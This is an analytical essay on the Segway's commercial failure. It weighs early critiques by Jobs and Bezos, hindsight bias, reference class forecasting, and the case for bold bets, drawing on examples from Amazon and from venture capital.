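Jobs thought a small foreign launch was foolish because Americans would hear about the machine on the internet, want one immediately and be unable to buy it. He thought this would waste $100 million of free publicity. He proposed giving machines to about ten universities, and perhaps Disney, for studies of safety and use. The company ended up with much the same problem, because the public could not order a Segway until about a year after the unveiling.

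Kemper's account also includes a doubt about whether Jobs would ride the machine to a grocery seven minutes away. This objection was more serious than the one about the shape, because a design firm could have changed the shape but couldn't have made the machine worth $5,000 for such short trips.

Techdirt's *Steve Jobs And Jeff Bezos Meet The Segway* accurately describes the two men as trashing some of the plans. They attacked the design and the launch, but not the business. Jobs wanted to invest $60 million, and the leaked book proposal quoted him comparing the invention's importance to that of the personal computer. Kemper came to see the meeting as an ambush, in which Doerr hoped to persuade Kamen that he needed Silicon Valley's money and expertise. If Kemper was right, the guests may have exaggerated the faults that Silicon Valley could fix.

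### Warnings and endorsements at the launch

A year later Bezos told Time that walking was a superb way to get around and driving was good for long distances. He then asked a more useful question, which was whether there was some "intermediate zone" in which the Segway would be better than all the alternatives.

Andy Grove, the chairman of the chipmaker Intel and by Time's account a deep sceptic, was unsure about consumers too. But he called the corporate market "almost unlimited", and said that supplying every Postal Service and FedEx carrier would keep Segway's maker busy for five years. Bezos was also confident about corporate customers. Time's reporter added his own warnings, recalling Preston Tucker, who filled his "car of the future" with safety innovations in the 1940s but made only 51 cars.

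The table compares the main predictions and doubts with what happened.

| Who and when | Prediction or doubt | Verdict | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2000 | The design is inelegant and looks too traditional | Right | Riders became a joke, though some people admired the machine | ZURB |
| Jobs, about 2000 | If enough people see it, cities will be designed around it | Wrong | Millions saw it, and cities stayed as they were | Time |
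| Bezos, 2000 | It will have no problem selling | Wrong | The company sold about 6,000 in 18 months | Slate |
| Bezos, 2000 | People may not be allowed to use it | Right in some cities, wrong in most states | 32 states allowed it by the end of 2002, but San Francisco banned it from pavements | Kemper's book |
| Bezos, 2001 | There may be no trip for which it beats walking and driving | Right | It sold mainly for patrols and tours | Time |
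| Bezos, 2001 | It will make a lot of money from companies | Wrong | Large corporate orders never came | Time |
| Grove, 2001 | Equipping all postal and FedEx carriers would mean five years of demand | Untested | The large postal order never came | Time |
| Grove, 2001 | It could attract a lot of lawsuits | Untested | Too few people rode one to tell | Time |
| Doerr, 2001 | People paid as much for early computers | Wrong as a guide to demand | Few people paid it for a Segway | Time |
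| A former car executive, 2001 | It will take market share from some carmaker | Wrong | It sold about 140,000 in 18 years | Time |
| Time's reporter, 2001 | $3,000 is a lot, and people may ask "Is that all it is?" | Right | The price rose to $5,000, and many people asked exactly that | Time |
| Reason, 2001 | It is just a scooter | Right about how buyers would see it | Cheaper scooters did the same job | Reason |

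The doubters did better than the enthusiasts, partly because they made weaker claims. Most of the endorsements were predictions of what would happen, while most of the warnings were only about what might. If the Segway had sold a million, Bezos would not have been wrong, because he had only asked whether there was a market. Nobody in the table predicted sales anywhere near 6,000 machines.

These people also can't be neatly divided into good and bad judges. Bezos had sensible doubts about consumers but was wrong about companies. Jobs saw what was wrong with the design and still wanted to invest. An investor in 2001 could have learned which questions to ask from Time magazine, but would have needed other sources to answer them.

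Some of the sharper warnings came later. In July 2002, the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups Oppose Addition of Segway Language Until Hearing on Safety Issues* (2002) urged senators not to open federally funded pavements to the machine. Shortly before consumer deliveries began in March 2003, The Independent compared the Segway with Clive Sinclair's C5, an electric tricycle that had failed in Britain in 1985. Kamen had already built the factory by then, but the same comparison could have been made in 2000.

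### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. It differs from outcome bias, in which knowing the result affects how good a decision looks.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave students a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some students nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the others that one of the four endings had happened. He then asked all of them how likely each ending had been, given the facts. Students who hadn't been told an ending gave a British victory a chance of about one in three. Those told that the British had won put it at well over half. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without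 knowing the ending, but knowing it still affected their answers.

Fischhoff also asked readers how relevant each fact in the account was, and their answers depended on which ending they had been given. This matters more for the Segway than the inflated probabilities. Time printed its article in December 2001, and Kemper wrote up the hotel meeting before anyone knew how the Segway would sell, though he could have revised his account for the book he published in 2003. But hindsight can still affect which of these warnings people remember. If the Segway had been a triumph, writers would still quote Jobs saying that it sucked, but as a funny story about how even Jobs could be wrong. They would treat Grove's delighted giggle, when Doerr shoved him in the chest and the machine kept him upright, as evidence that a famous sceptic had recognised its promise.

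So it would be unfair to say that Kamen and Doerr should have known the Segway would fail because Bezos had asked about an intermediate zone. But some of the evidence didn't require hindsight. Anyone in 2001 could compare the Segway's speed and planned price with a bicycle's and ask who would pay the difference. That comparison couldn't have ruled out a decent niche business, which the Segway more or less became, but it was a good reason to doubt a forecast of $1 billion in sales in record time.

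### The scooters that came later

Bezos's intermediate zone turned out to exist. Ninebot, which has owned Segway since 2015, has sold more than 16 million electric kick scooters under its own brands, according to 杨 (2026), *九号公司：2026年上半年营业收入143.6亿元，同比增长22.3%*. That is more than a hundred times the number of Segways ever sold. Even at $100 each, the scooters would have brought in $1.6 billion.

Retail sales of these scooters rose 28% from a year earlier to 1.70 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter they were 998 million yuan, and growth slowed to about 4%, according to 第一财经's *九号公司2026年前三季度实现营收219.43亿元，继续加码研发* (2026). The total for the nine months was roughly $400 million. This excludes Ninebot's largest business, electric two-wheelers, of which it sold 4.1 million in 2025, China Daily reports. One entry-level range of kick scooters, the E2, has passed one million sales,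 according to a Segway press release (2026).

Ninebot also makes scooters for rental fleets. One Segway factory in Changzhou reportedly makes more than 5,000 electric scooters a day (Musa, 2026, *Segway unveils fresh shared micromobility vehicle lineup at Changzhou Summit*). At that rate, it would match the Segway's lifetime sales in 28 days. Kamen's officials had imagined making 2,000 machines a day, so if anything they underestimated the eventual scale.

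Kamen was right that large numbers of people would ride small electric vehicles on city trips that are too long to walk, but they chose kick scooters rather than Segways. Kois came to think that the Segway was a work of genius when the world needed "a good-enough piece of crap". A kick scooter has one wheel behind the other, and its rider balances it like a bicycle, so it doesn't need the gyroscopes and ten microprocessors that helped make the Segway so expensive to develop.

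Timing mattered too, because cheap scooters already existed but did not change city travel at the time. In 2004 The New Atlantis described an explosion of interest in petrol and battery scooters, along with a much cheaper imitation Segway that had a third wheel instead of a balancing system. Over the next decade or so, batteries became lighter and cheaper, and smartphones let people rent a scooter for a few minutes without having to buy, charge or store it.

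Being too early doesn't seem to fully explain the Segway's failure, because it didn't take off when conditions improved. When rental scooters spread through American cities in 2018, the Segway was still on sale, had a famous name, and belonged to Ninebot, which knew how to sell small electric vehicles. Ninebot stopped making it two years later.

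## The view that the forecast was the mistake

Kamen and his engineers knew far more about the Segway than any outsider, and that knowledge may have helped mislead them. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, and so neglect the record of earlier plans when judging a new one. (They think the same habit makes managers too cautious about individual gambles.) Planners who take this "inside view" build a forecast from the details of their own project, instead of starting with what happened to similar projects, which is the outside view.

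If this is right, the Segway was a failure of judgement, and Kamen's appetite for risk had little to do with it. If he really had "no doubts at all", as he told his employees, he had little reason to think he was taking a large risk.

### Why detailed plans come out too optimistic

Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had made the mistake himself. Collins retells the story in *The outside view*. Kahneman was working with a team on a textbook about judgement and decision-making, and he asked each member to write down how long a draft would take. Every answer, including that of a curriculum expert on the team, fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.

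The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman later conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's informal survey was not up to scientific standards. One such survey can't show that the outside view is generally accurate, but the story shows that people can know a base rate and still not use it.

Part of the explanation is that small risks compound. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right, and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner who checks them one at a time finds nothing alarming. The Segway needed states to change their laws, companies to order in bulk and consumers to accept the price, among other things. Its backers could have been far too confident about the whole plan without badly misjudging any part of it.

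In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) also blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers. They describe an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A business plan is a more persuasive anchor than a wheel because people have worked hard on it. Segway's officials had in mind a factory that could make roughly half a million machines a year, so a forecast of perhaps 100,000 sales may well have seemed cautious by comparison.

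Lovallo and Kahneman brought the argument to executives in *Delusions of Success* (2003) and added competitor neglect, which means planning as if rivals will not interfere. Kamen worried that Honda or Ford would copy the machine, but his real competition was the bicycle.

In *Delusions of Success*, a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, Bent Flyvbjerg (2003) argued that they underrate how often people deliberately "cook" forecasts to get ventures started. Flyvbjerg studies large building projects, where the money usually belongs to someone else. The politicians behind the Sydney Opera House, for example, publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars to win approval before an election, and the building cost 102 million. This explanation doesn't fit Kamen very well, because he owned most of the company and would have been deceiving mainly himself. Doerr had more to gain from exaggerating, though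 his firm's money was also at risk.

### How reference class forecasting works

Lovallo and Kahneman turned the outside view into a five-step procedure, which Flyvbjerg and others call reference class forecasting. Their example is a studio executive forecasting a new film's ticket sales.

1. **Choose a class of similar past cases.** The executive might pick recent films in the same genre with similar stars and budgets. The class has to be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
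2. **Find out how those cases turned out.** In the example, the films sold $40 million of tickets on average. One in ten sold less than $2 million, and one in twenty sold more than $120 million.
3. **Guess where the new case falls.** The executive thinks this film is better than most and guesses $95 million.
4. **Estimate how reliable such guesses are.** Ideally, this is the correlation between the executive's past forecasts and the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The example uses 0.6.
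5. **Move the guess towards the class average.** The less reliable the guess, the further it should move.

The last step uses a formula:

corrected forecast = class average + correlation × (guess − class average).

For the film, that gives $40 million + 0.6 × $55 million = $73 million. In the passage that Collins reproduces, Lovallo and Kahneman got $62 million because they applied the correlation the wrong way round. In their version, a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to replace her forecast with the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the formula correctly in an example about a railway whose planners expect to spend $4 billion. Similar railways cost $7 billion on average, so the corrected forecast at the same correlation is $5.2 billion.

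The procedure also changes how sure the forecaster should be. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the forecaster should widen the range of likely outcomes to match the range in the class. The studio executive would then have to plan for the possibility of selling less than $2 million in tickets. Widening the range corrects overprecision, which moving the best guess does not do.

### Which machines the Segway resembled

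The obvious reference class for the Segway is new personal vehicles, which includes a discouraging example, the Sinclair C5. Clive Sinclair had made a fortune from cheap home computers when he launched this low electric tricycle in Britain in January 1985. It cost £399 and could reach 15 miles an hour, and a recent change in the law let people ride it without a driving licence. Sinclair hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year but had sold about 5,000 when his vehicle company went into receivership that October. Both his forecast and his sales were close to the Segway's first-year figures.

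Kamen could have pointed out that Segway riders stood upright on the pavement, while C5 riders sat close to the ground among lorries. But not all the differences favoured him, because the C5 was much cheaper.

One failure is a very small reference class, however, and adding one more vehicle can change the forecast a great deal. Honda launched the Super Cub, a light motorcycle, in Japan in 1958 and planned to sell 30,000 a month, nearly as ambitious a target as Kamen's. Honda sold 168,000 in 1959, the first full year, and has since made more than 100 million.

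The Segway may belong with other expensive new machines for consumers rather than with vehicles. Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that a manager planning a chemical plant with a new process compare it with other plants that use new processes, even if those plants make different chemicals, because the newness of the technology may matter more than the product. Doerr treated the Segway this way when he compared its price with that of early personal computers. Apple's Macintosh, which cost $2,495 in 1984, sold about 70,000 units in its first hundred days, a pace of roughly 250,000 a year.

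The Macintosh comes to mind because it succeeded, and forecasters who rely on memory tend to recall successes. Broader samples include more failures. Shortform's *Idea generation*, a summary of the psychologist Adam Grant's book *Originals*, reports that 47% of companies that pioneered a market failed, compared with 8% of those that came later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 80% of start-ups, across many industries, missed their market-share targets. These figures suggest that the Segway had perhaps an even chance of surviving and a much smaller chance of doing as well as its makers hoped.

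A third possible class is new urban railways, which also depend on people changing how they get around. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe 44 of them, with ridership on average 50% lower than forecast. The same shortfall would reduce a forecast of 100,000 Segways to 50,000.

| Comparison | What happened | First-year Segway sales it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair C5 | About 5,000 sold in 1985 | 5,000 | A single case, in a smaller country |
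| New urban railways | Half the forecast ridership | 50,000 | Passengers buy a ticket, not a vehicle |
| Honda Super Cub | 168,000 sold in 1959 | 168,000 | An extreme success |
| Apple Macintosh | About 70,000 sold in 100 days | 250,000 | A famous success, and a computer |

The highest of these figures is 50 times the lowest, so someone who already believes in a new machine can choose a class of older machines that supports that belief. The argument then shifts to which older machines the new one resembles. Scaling the C5's sales up to the US population would also raise the lowest figure to about 25,000.

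The fourth step, estimating the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, is also hard, because Kamen had never forecast the sales of a consumer product and so had no record to calculate it from. If a cautious investor had chosen 0.2 and used the C5's unscaled sales of 5,000 as the baseline, the officials' guess of 100,000 would have been corrected to 5,000 + 0.2 × 95,000 = 24,000. With the railways' baseline of 50,000, it would have been corrected to 50,000 + 0.2 × 50,000 = 60,000. These forecasts would have been four and ten times too high, while the officials' guess was 17 times too high.

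But Kamen also had to decide how large a factory to build, and the choice of reference class hardly mattered there. Even the Macintosh sold only about half as fast as the factory was meant to make Segways. An investor who couldn't decide whether to compare the Segway with the C5 or the Macintosh could still have concluded that the factory was much too big for the first year.

A forecaster could have called Doerr's prediction very unlikely without seeing the machine, whichever reference class they used, because only one company at a time can hold the record for reaching $1 billion in sales fastest. But they would have said the same about the company that eventually broke the record. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, a drawback that matters much more to a venture capitalist than to someone planning a railway.

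### Evidence that the method works

Most of the evidence comes from Flyvbjerg's work on public projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites an earlier study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl that found average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Because overruns are much more common than savings, a planner can improve a typical cost forecast just by raising it.

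Britain's Department for Transport has made planners do this. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the rules, planners of a road scheme add 15% to the estimated cost if the funder will accept a 50% risk of an overrun, and 32% if it will accept only a 20% risk. For a railway, they add 40% even if the funder will accept a 50% risk.

The first practical use of the method was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added an allowance of 25%, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers who used a class of 46 comparable rail projects estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being exceeded, and a budget of £400 million a 20% chance. The city built a different route, which opened in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million. The forecast for the original line therefore can't be properly tested, but it seems unlikely that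 the reviewers' estimates were too high.

The evidence that ordinary forecasts are biased is much stronger than the evidence that forecasts made with the method later came true. Some direct evidence does support the method. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that people forecast significantly more accurately when simple questions prompt them to take an outside view. Collins cites a 2012 study by Lovallo and others of private equity decisions, which are closer to the Segway's financing. In that study, the outside view did better than the few analogies investors already had in mind. Doerr's comparison with early computers was an analogy of this kind.

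According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 and called it beneficial for "non-routine projects". But planners can compare even an unusual railway with dozens of finished ones that have known budgets and passenger counts. An investor in 2000 would have had to assemble a comparison class for the Segway from scratch, and much of the data would have come from companies that no longer existed.

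### Success in another field

According to Shortform's summary of *Originals* (2016), Grant, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argues that great success in their own fields made the Segway's backers overrate their judgement of transport. They compared the machine with earlier disruptive technologies and paid too little attention to its price and to what people needed. Grant argues that Kamen's own successes misled him too, and discusses the view that Kamen is better at solving problems other people give him than at finding problems worth solving. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Grant described the Segway as a case of an entrepreneur who was overconfident in an idea and didn't find out whether people would want, trust or buy it.

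Kamen's record partly supports the point about problems. In the 1970s his brother, a medical student, told him that doctors had no good way to give patients small, steady doses of a drug, and Kamen built a portable infusion pump. Later the medical company Baxter wanted a better dialysis machine, and DEKA made one small enough to use at home. Kamen found the next problem himself, when he saw a man in a wheelchair struggling to get over a kerb. He also chose to work on the Stirling engine, a nineteenth-century design that can use almost any fuel because its heat comes from outside the cylinder. He hoped it would supply electricity and clean water to poor villages.

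| Product | Who identified the need | Who sold it | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Kamen's brother | Kamen's first company, then Baxter | Success |
| Home dialysis machine | Baxter | Baxter | Success |
| iBOT wheelchair | Kamen | Johnson & Johnson | Sold badly and left the market in 2009 |
| Stirling engine | Kamen | No company on a large scale | Never reached a mass market |
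| Segway | Nobody, since it was a by-product of the iBOT | Kamen's company | A small niche |

Of the five products, only the two successes began with a need that someone else had identified. Who sold them seems to matter less. Kamen made and sold the infusion pump himself before Baxter bought the business, and the iBOT failed despite Johnson & Johnson's experience with hospitals.

Five products are too few to prove much. The two successes also both treated serious illnesses, and patients rarely paid the full price themselves, whereas the Segway was a convenience that riders or their employers had to pay for. Kamen's brother and Baxter may have been better at spotting needs than Kamen was, or it may be easier to sell a machine that keeps people alive.

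The investors also had less evidence than the table shows. In the spring of 2000 the iBOT was not yet on sale and the Stirling engine was unfinished, so Kamen's record consisted mainly of two successful medical products. An investor who chose "machines invented by Dean Kamen" as the reference class would have found it very encouraging.

McKinsey Quarterly describes how EMI, best known for its music business, backed the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield's work on the CT scanner despite having little experience of diagnostics or of selling to hospitals. EMI took about five years to release its first scanner, and competitors with established sales networks overtook it. It lost money and left the market. Kamen's inexperience hurt him in a different way. He had few rivals, but not many people wanted his product, whereas hospitals badly wanted scanners.

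The former car executive quoted in Time's cover story was too optimistic about the Segway, and the most useful doubts in it came from Bezos, who had made his name selling books online. This doesn't support the view that the backers were misled by their success in other fields. If they were, people who knew transport should have judged the Segway better.

Experience in transport may not have helped. Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn it. A car executive sees the results of many new cars but very few new kinds of vehicle. Doerr's experience with start-ups was more relevant in one respect, because he had watched many new products succeed or fail.

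Grant's own counterexample also makes the theory harder to apply. NBC's comedy executives turned down the pilot of *Seinfeld*, and Rick Ludwin, who ran variety shows and specials, rescued it. *Six Ways to be an 'Original'* (Grant, 2017) says Ludwin could take the risk only because he lacked the others' years of experience with sitcoms. So being an outsider helped Ludwin but hurt the Segway's backers. Grant could reply that Ludwin at least worked in television, but an investor in 2000 would still have needed to know how far outside a field is too far.

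### Who can pick a good new idea

Grant relies heavily on a study by Justin Berg, his former doctoral student. In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Berg asked who is best at predicting whether a new idea will succeed. He studied the circus, where performers invent acts and managers decide which ones to stage.

Berg and two circus veterans collected more than 150 videos of acts from around the world. Berg recruited 339 circus professionals (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 laypeople to forecast how the public would respond. Each forecaster watched ten videos, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and predicted what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public. Each rated one video on a seven-point scale and could share it online or give the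 performers part of a small cash bonus. *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the design most fully.

The performers judged their own acts poorly, ranking them on average two places too high out of ten, but they judged other people's acts better than the managers did. The managers did no better than the laypeople, and people with both jobs fell between the performers and the managers. Grant reports in *Run It By Your Peers* that performers were about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often people would share other performers' videos. Managers were also 56% more likely to rank a strong, novel act at least five places too low.

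Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that most of the circus managers had once been creators. Berg suspected that the job itself had changed how they thought, because creators spend time looking for new possibilities while managers mostly compare ideas with what has worked before.

Berg tested this in a laboratory experiment, randomly assigning some participants to think up new products and others to describe criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already assessed, and the best of the four was also highly novel. People who had been thinking up products were significantly more likely to rank it first. Grant presents this as a five-minute exercise that made managers as good as performers at judging new ideas. That goes too far, because Berg's "managers" were ordinary participants given that role for the experiment.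 In his published summary, Berg says only that the creators' advantage "may be tied" to the way they think.

The study fits Kamen, who overrated his own invention as the performers did, much better than it fits his backers. Berg's managers undervalued novelty and so produced false negatives, but the Segway was a false positive, and its investors liked it partly because it was so new. Grant advises showing an idea to fellow creators, which Kamen did, rather late, when he met Jobs and Bezos. Jobs had helped to create several famous products and had no stake in this one, but he still wanted to invest despite his criticism.

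Another of Berg's findings might explain Jobs's mistake. Buchanan, in *How Incredibly Creative People Come Up With Breakthrough Ideas*, reports that creators who had succeeded before were worse at judging other people's acts, especially if their own successful acts had been poor. Berg thinks they learned the wrong lesson from an undeserved hit and then looked for the same qualities elsewhere. This finding is the closest in the study to Grant's argument about success, but the performers had succeeded in the circus and were judging other circus acts, so Berg did not test whether success in computers gives people false confidence about scooters. Berg's explanation also fits Jobs less well because Jobs had earned his successes.

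The circus audience also had very little at stake. Watching a video takes a few minutes, sharing it is free, and the money came from a bonus Berg had provided. People who enjoyed trying a Segway, as Andy Grove did, might well have rated it seven out of seven, but Kamen would have learned little from those ratings about how many of these people would pay $5,000 for one.

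## The view that large bets are worth making even if most fail

A forecaster who compared the Segway with earlier machines would have predicted far lower sales than its officials did, but that forecast alone wouldn't have settled whether to invest. A venture that will probably fail can still be worth backing if success would pay enough. People who take this view tend to think that willingness to make large bets is scarcer than judgement in choosing them, and that companies miss out on more by refusing good risky ventures than they lose by backing bad ones.

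### Bezos's argument

The view's best-known advocate is Jeff Bezos, who had asked whether people would be allowed to ride the Segway and whether they would have any use for it. In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, he wrote that anyone offered "a ten percent chance of a 100 times payoff" should take it every time, even though the bet will fail nine times out of ten. Such a bet returns an average of $10 for each dollar staked. Bezos compared business with baseball, where a batter can score at most four runs with one swing. A company occasionally scores 1,000, so one success can pay for many failures. Very large returns often come from betting against conventional wisdom, which he wrote is "usually right", so he expected plenty of failures.

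The argument is easy to accept because Bezos supplied the odds, but founders and investors have to estimate them. At a 100-fold payoff, a 1% chance is enough to break even, so an investor could overrate the chance tenfold and still not lose money on average. With something new, the estimate could be wrong by more than that. Bezos had allowed for this in his first shareholder letter, in 1997, where he promised "bold rather than timid investment decisions", but only where Amazon saw "a sufficient probability" of gaining an advantage as the market leader.

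In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2018, Jeff Bezos argued that failures should grow with the company, because otherwise its inventions would soon be too small to matter. He thought occasional multibillion-dollar failures would be about right for a company of Amazon's size. Relative to revenue, risking that much may be no bolder than what Amazon did when it was small. A $10 million failure in 1997 would have cost about 7% of the year's revenue. The same share of Amazon's 2025 revenue would be $49 billion.

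Bezos wanted Amazon to make many bets that it could afford to lose, partly so that it would never have to stake everything on one idea. Fortune (2014) quotes him telling a conference that companies which stop experimenting end up in a desperate position, where all they can do is make a "Hail Mary bet" (a Hail Mary is a long, hopeful pass at the end of an American football game).

### What Amazon's own bets cost

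Amazon's clearest failure was the Fire Phone, launched in the summer of 2014. Within months, Amazon cut the price to 99 cents with a two-year contract. Seetharaman reported in *Amazon Reports $170 Million Writedown Due to Unsold 'Fire' Phones* that the company then took a $170 million charge, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and still had about $83 million worth of phones in stock. The whole project must have cost more, since this charge doesn't appear to include the engineers' work.

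The great success is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Bezos wrote that no one had asked for it and that Amazon began it on "a hunch". Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, AWS takes about 21 hours to earn operating income equal to the Fire Phone write-down.

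Bezos's other success, the Echo, is harder to classify. It is a speaker that people operate by talking to its assistant, Alexa, and Bezos wrote that Amazon moved developers and lessons to it from the phone. Customers had bought more than 100 million Alexa devices by the time of his 2018 letter. But the division that makes these and Amazon's other devices lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that GeekWire summarises. That is about 150 times the Fire Phone write-down. Fortune (2022) noted that many customers used Alexa for only a few functions, few of which earned Amazon anything.

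Amazon told GeekWire that it values devices by how customers use its services, not just by device sales, and that the division had created numerous profitable businesses. Its managers had used a measure called "downstream impact", which credited a device with what its owners spent elsewhere at Amazon. Some of that spending was probably additional, but the measure also made it easier to keep funding a product that lost money. The phone, by contrast, failed so obviously that Amazon stopped funding it. The Echo may yet turn out well. In Amazon's letter for 2025, Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, counted 600 million active Alexa devices and apps and wrote that customers were making three times as many purchases through a new version.

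Even if all $25 billion was wasted, AWS now earns that much in a little over four months. This supports Bezos's claim that one big winner can pay for many losers, but it doesn't show that the losers were good bets, since Amazon would have been richer without them. Their cost makes sense only if Amazon could not have known beforehand which project would be the next AWS.

Persistence sometimes paid off too. Amazon failed twice to attract independent sellers, with services called Auctions and zShops, before it launched Marketplace. By 2018 independent sellers accounted for 58% of the merchandise sold on Amazon by value. Giving up after the second failure would have looked sensible. However, Kamen was also persistent, and shareholder letters about the lessons of bold bets come from the companies that survived them, not from those that went bankrupt. Bezos acknowledged in 2015 that Amazon had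 enjoyed a "bountiful supply" of luck.

As its bets have grown, Amazon has asked for better evidence before making them. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on data centres for artificial intelligence. That is more than the $168 billion its operations brought in over the previous 12 months. Jassy wrote that Amazon was not spending the money "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to using much of the new capacity. He wrote that companies should "bet big" on the most important changes in technology, but that recognising them "requires judgment".

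### A few winners among many losers

Venture capital firms earn their returns from bets like these. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate the value of many companies that were sold quietly or left to linger, but a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

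They also obtained records from one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each venture when they first invested in it, but the correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The ventures that did extremely well had received much the same range of scores as those that flopped.

If experienced investors can barely rank the ventures they fund, boldness seems more useful than judgement, because investors who fund more ventures have more chances of owning a winner. But the records cover only ventures that the partners had already selected from a larger pool. The partners may have been good at rejecting hopeless ideas, even if they could barely rank the ventures they funded.

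Refusing a winner can also cost far more than backing a loser, because an investor who backs a failure can lose only the stake. In 1999 a friend asked David Cowan of Bessemer Ventures to meet the founders of Google, two students who were renting her garage. He is said to have asked how he could leave the house without going near the garage. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google that year, and by 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times its money. An investment by Cowan might also have returned hundreds of times the stake.

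But an investor who says yes more often to avoid missing the next Google can still lose money. Suppose that one start-up in a thousand turns out like Google and the rest return nothing. Putting $12.5 million into every one of them would cost $12.5 billion and bring back $4 billion. To break even, the investor would have to find at least one Google in every 320 ventures, which means rejecting at least 680 of the failures.

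For the same reason, the lopsided returns do not prove that bold investing pays. Lottery prizes are lopsided too, and the average ticket loses money. Kerr and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. They compared venture-backed companies with others that began in the same years and industries with the same number of employees. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had shut down, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed only two-thirds as many as theirs. Venture capitalists may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, and the comparison measured jobs, not investors' profits.

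### Managers who turn down good risks

There is more direct evidence that people inside large companies refuse bets they should take. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes a survey in which 1,500 executives from 90 countries considered a hypothetical investment that would have been worth making even with a 75% chance of loss. Most would accept it only if the chance of loss was between 1% and 20%. If a loss meant losing the whole stake, the investment had to return more than four times its cost when it succeeded. An executive who would tolerate no more than a 20% chance of loss was therefore requiring an average return of more than $3.20 for every dollar invested.

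The executives were almost as cautious when the investment was a tenth the size. That caution is harder to defend, because the smaller loss may be trivial to a company that the larger one might ruin.

The article attributes managers' caution to loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and narrow framing, which means judging each project as if it were the only one. In one example, a manager can invest $50 million in a project that is equally likely to return $100 million or nothing. By McKinsey's calculation, a typical loss-averse manager would invest only if success paid almost $170 million. If she could pool ten such projects, she would accept about $103 million from each success. Each project would be just as risky, but all ten are very unlikely to fail together unless they depend on the same thing.

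Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman made a similar case in their 2020 Harvard Business Review article, *Your Company Is Too Risk-Averse*. One of them recalls in McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* that a project's contribution to the company's overall risk mattered, not how risky the project was by itself.

The executives' caution may come from how their companies judge them rather than from their own taste for risk. Many companies hold a manager responsible for the result of a single project, even when much of it was out of her control. She bears the blame if it fails, while the shareholders take most of the profit if it succeeds, so even a bold manager might choose the safe project. Oil companies have partly solved this problem by rewarding exploration managers for the combined results of as many as 20 wells.

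Economists usually treat dislike of risk as a preference, like a dislike of spicy food. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, argue that managers' dislike of risk is often an error they could correct by thinking harder. If so, appetite for risk is less distinct from judgement than it first appears. A manager who refuses a small, favourable bet because she ignores all the others she will make has a low appetite for risk, but the cause is poor reasoning.

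If managers are both too cautious and too optimistic, reducing only their caution could make their decisions worse. Suppose an executive believes that every project is twice as likely to succeed as it is, and each success returns four times its cost. If she requires what she thinks is an 80% chance of success, a project that just qualifies has a true chance of 40% and returns an average of $1.60 per dollar, because her caution partly offsets her optimism. If a consultant persuades her to accept anything that seems to break even, she will approve projects that she thinks have a 25% chance. Their true chance is 12.5%, and they return an average of 50 cents per dollar.

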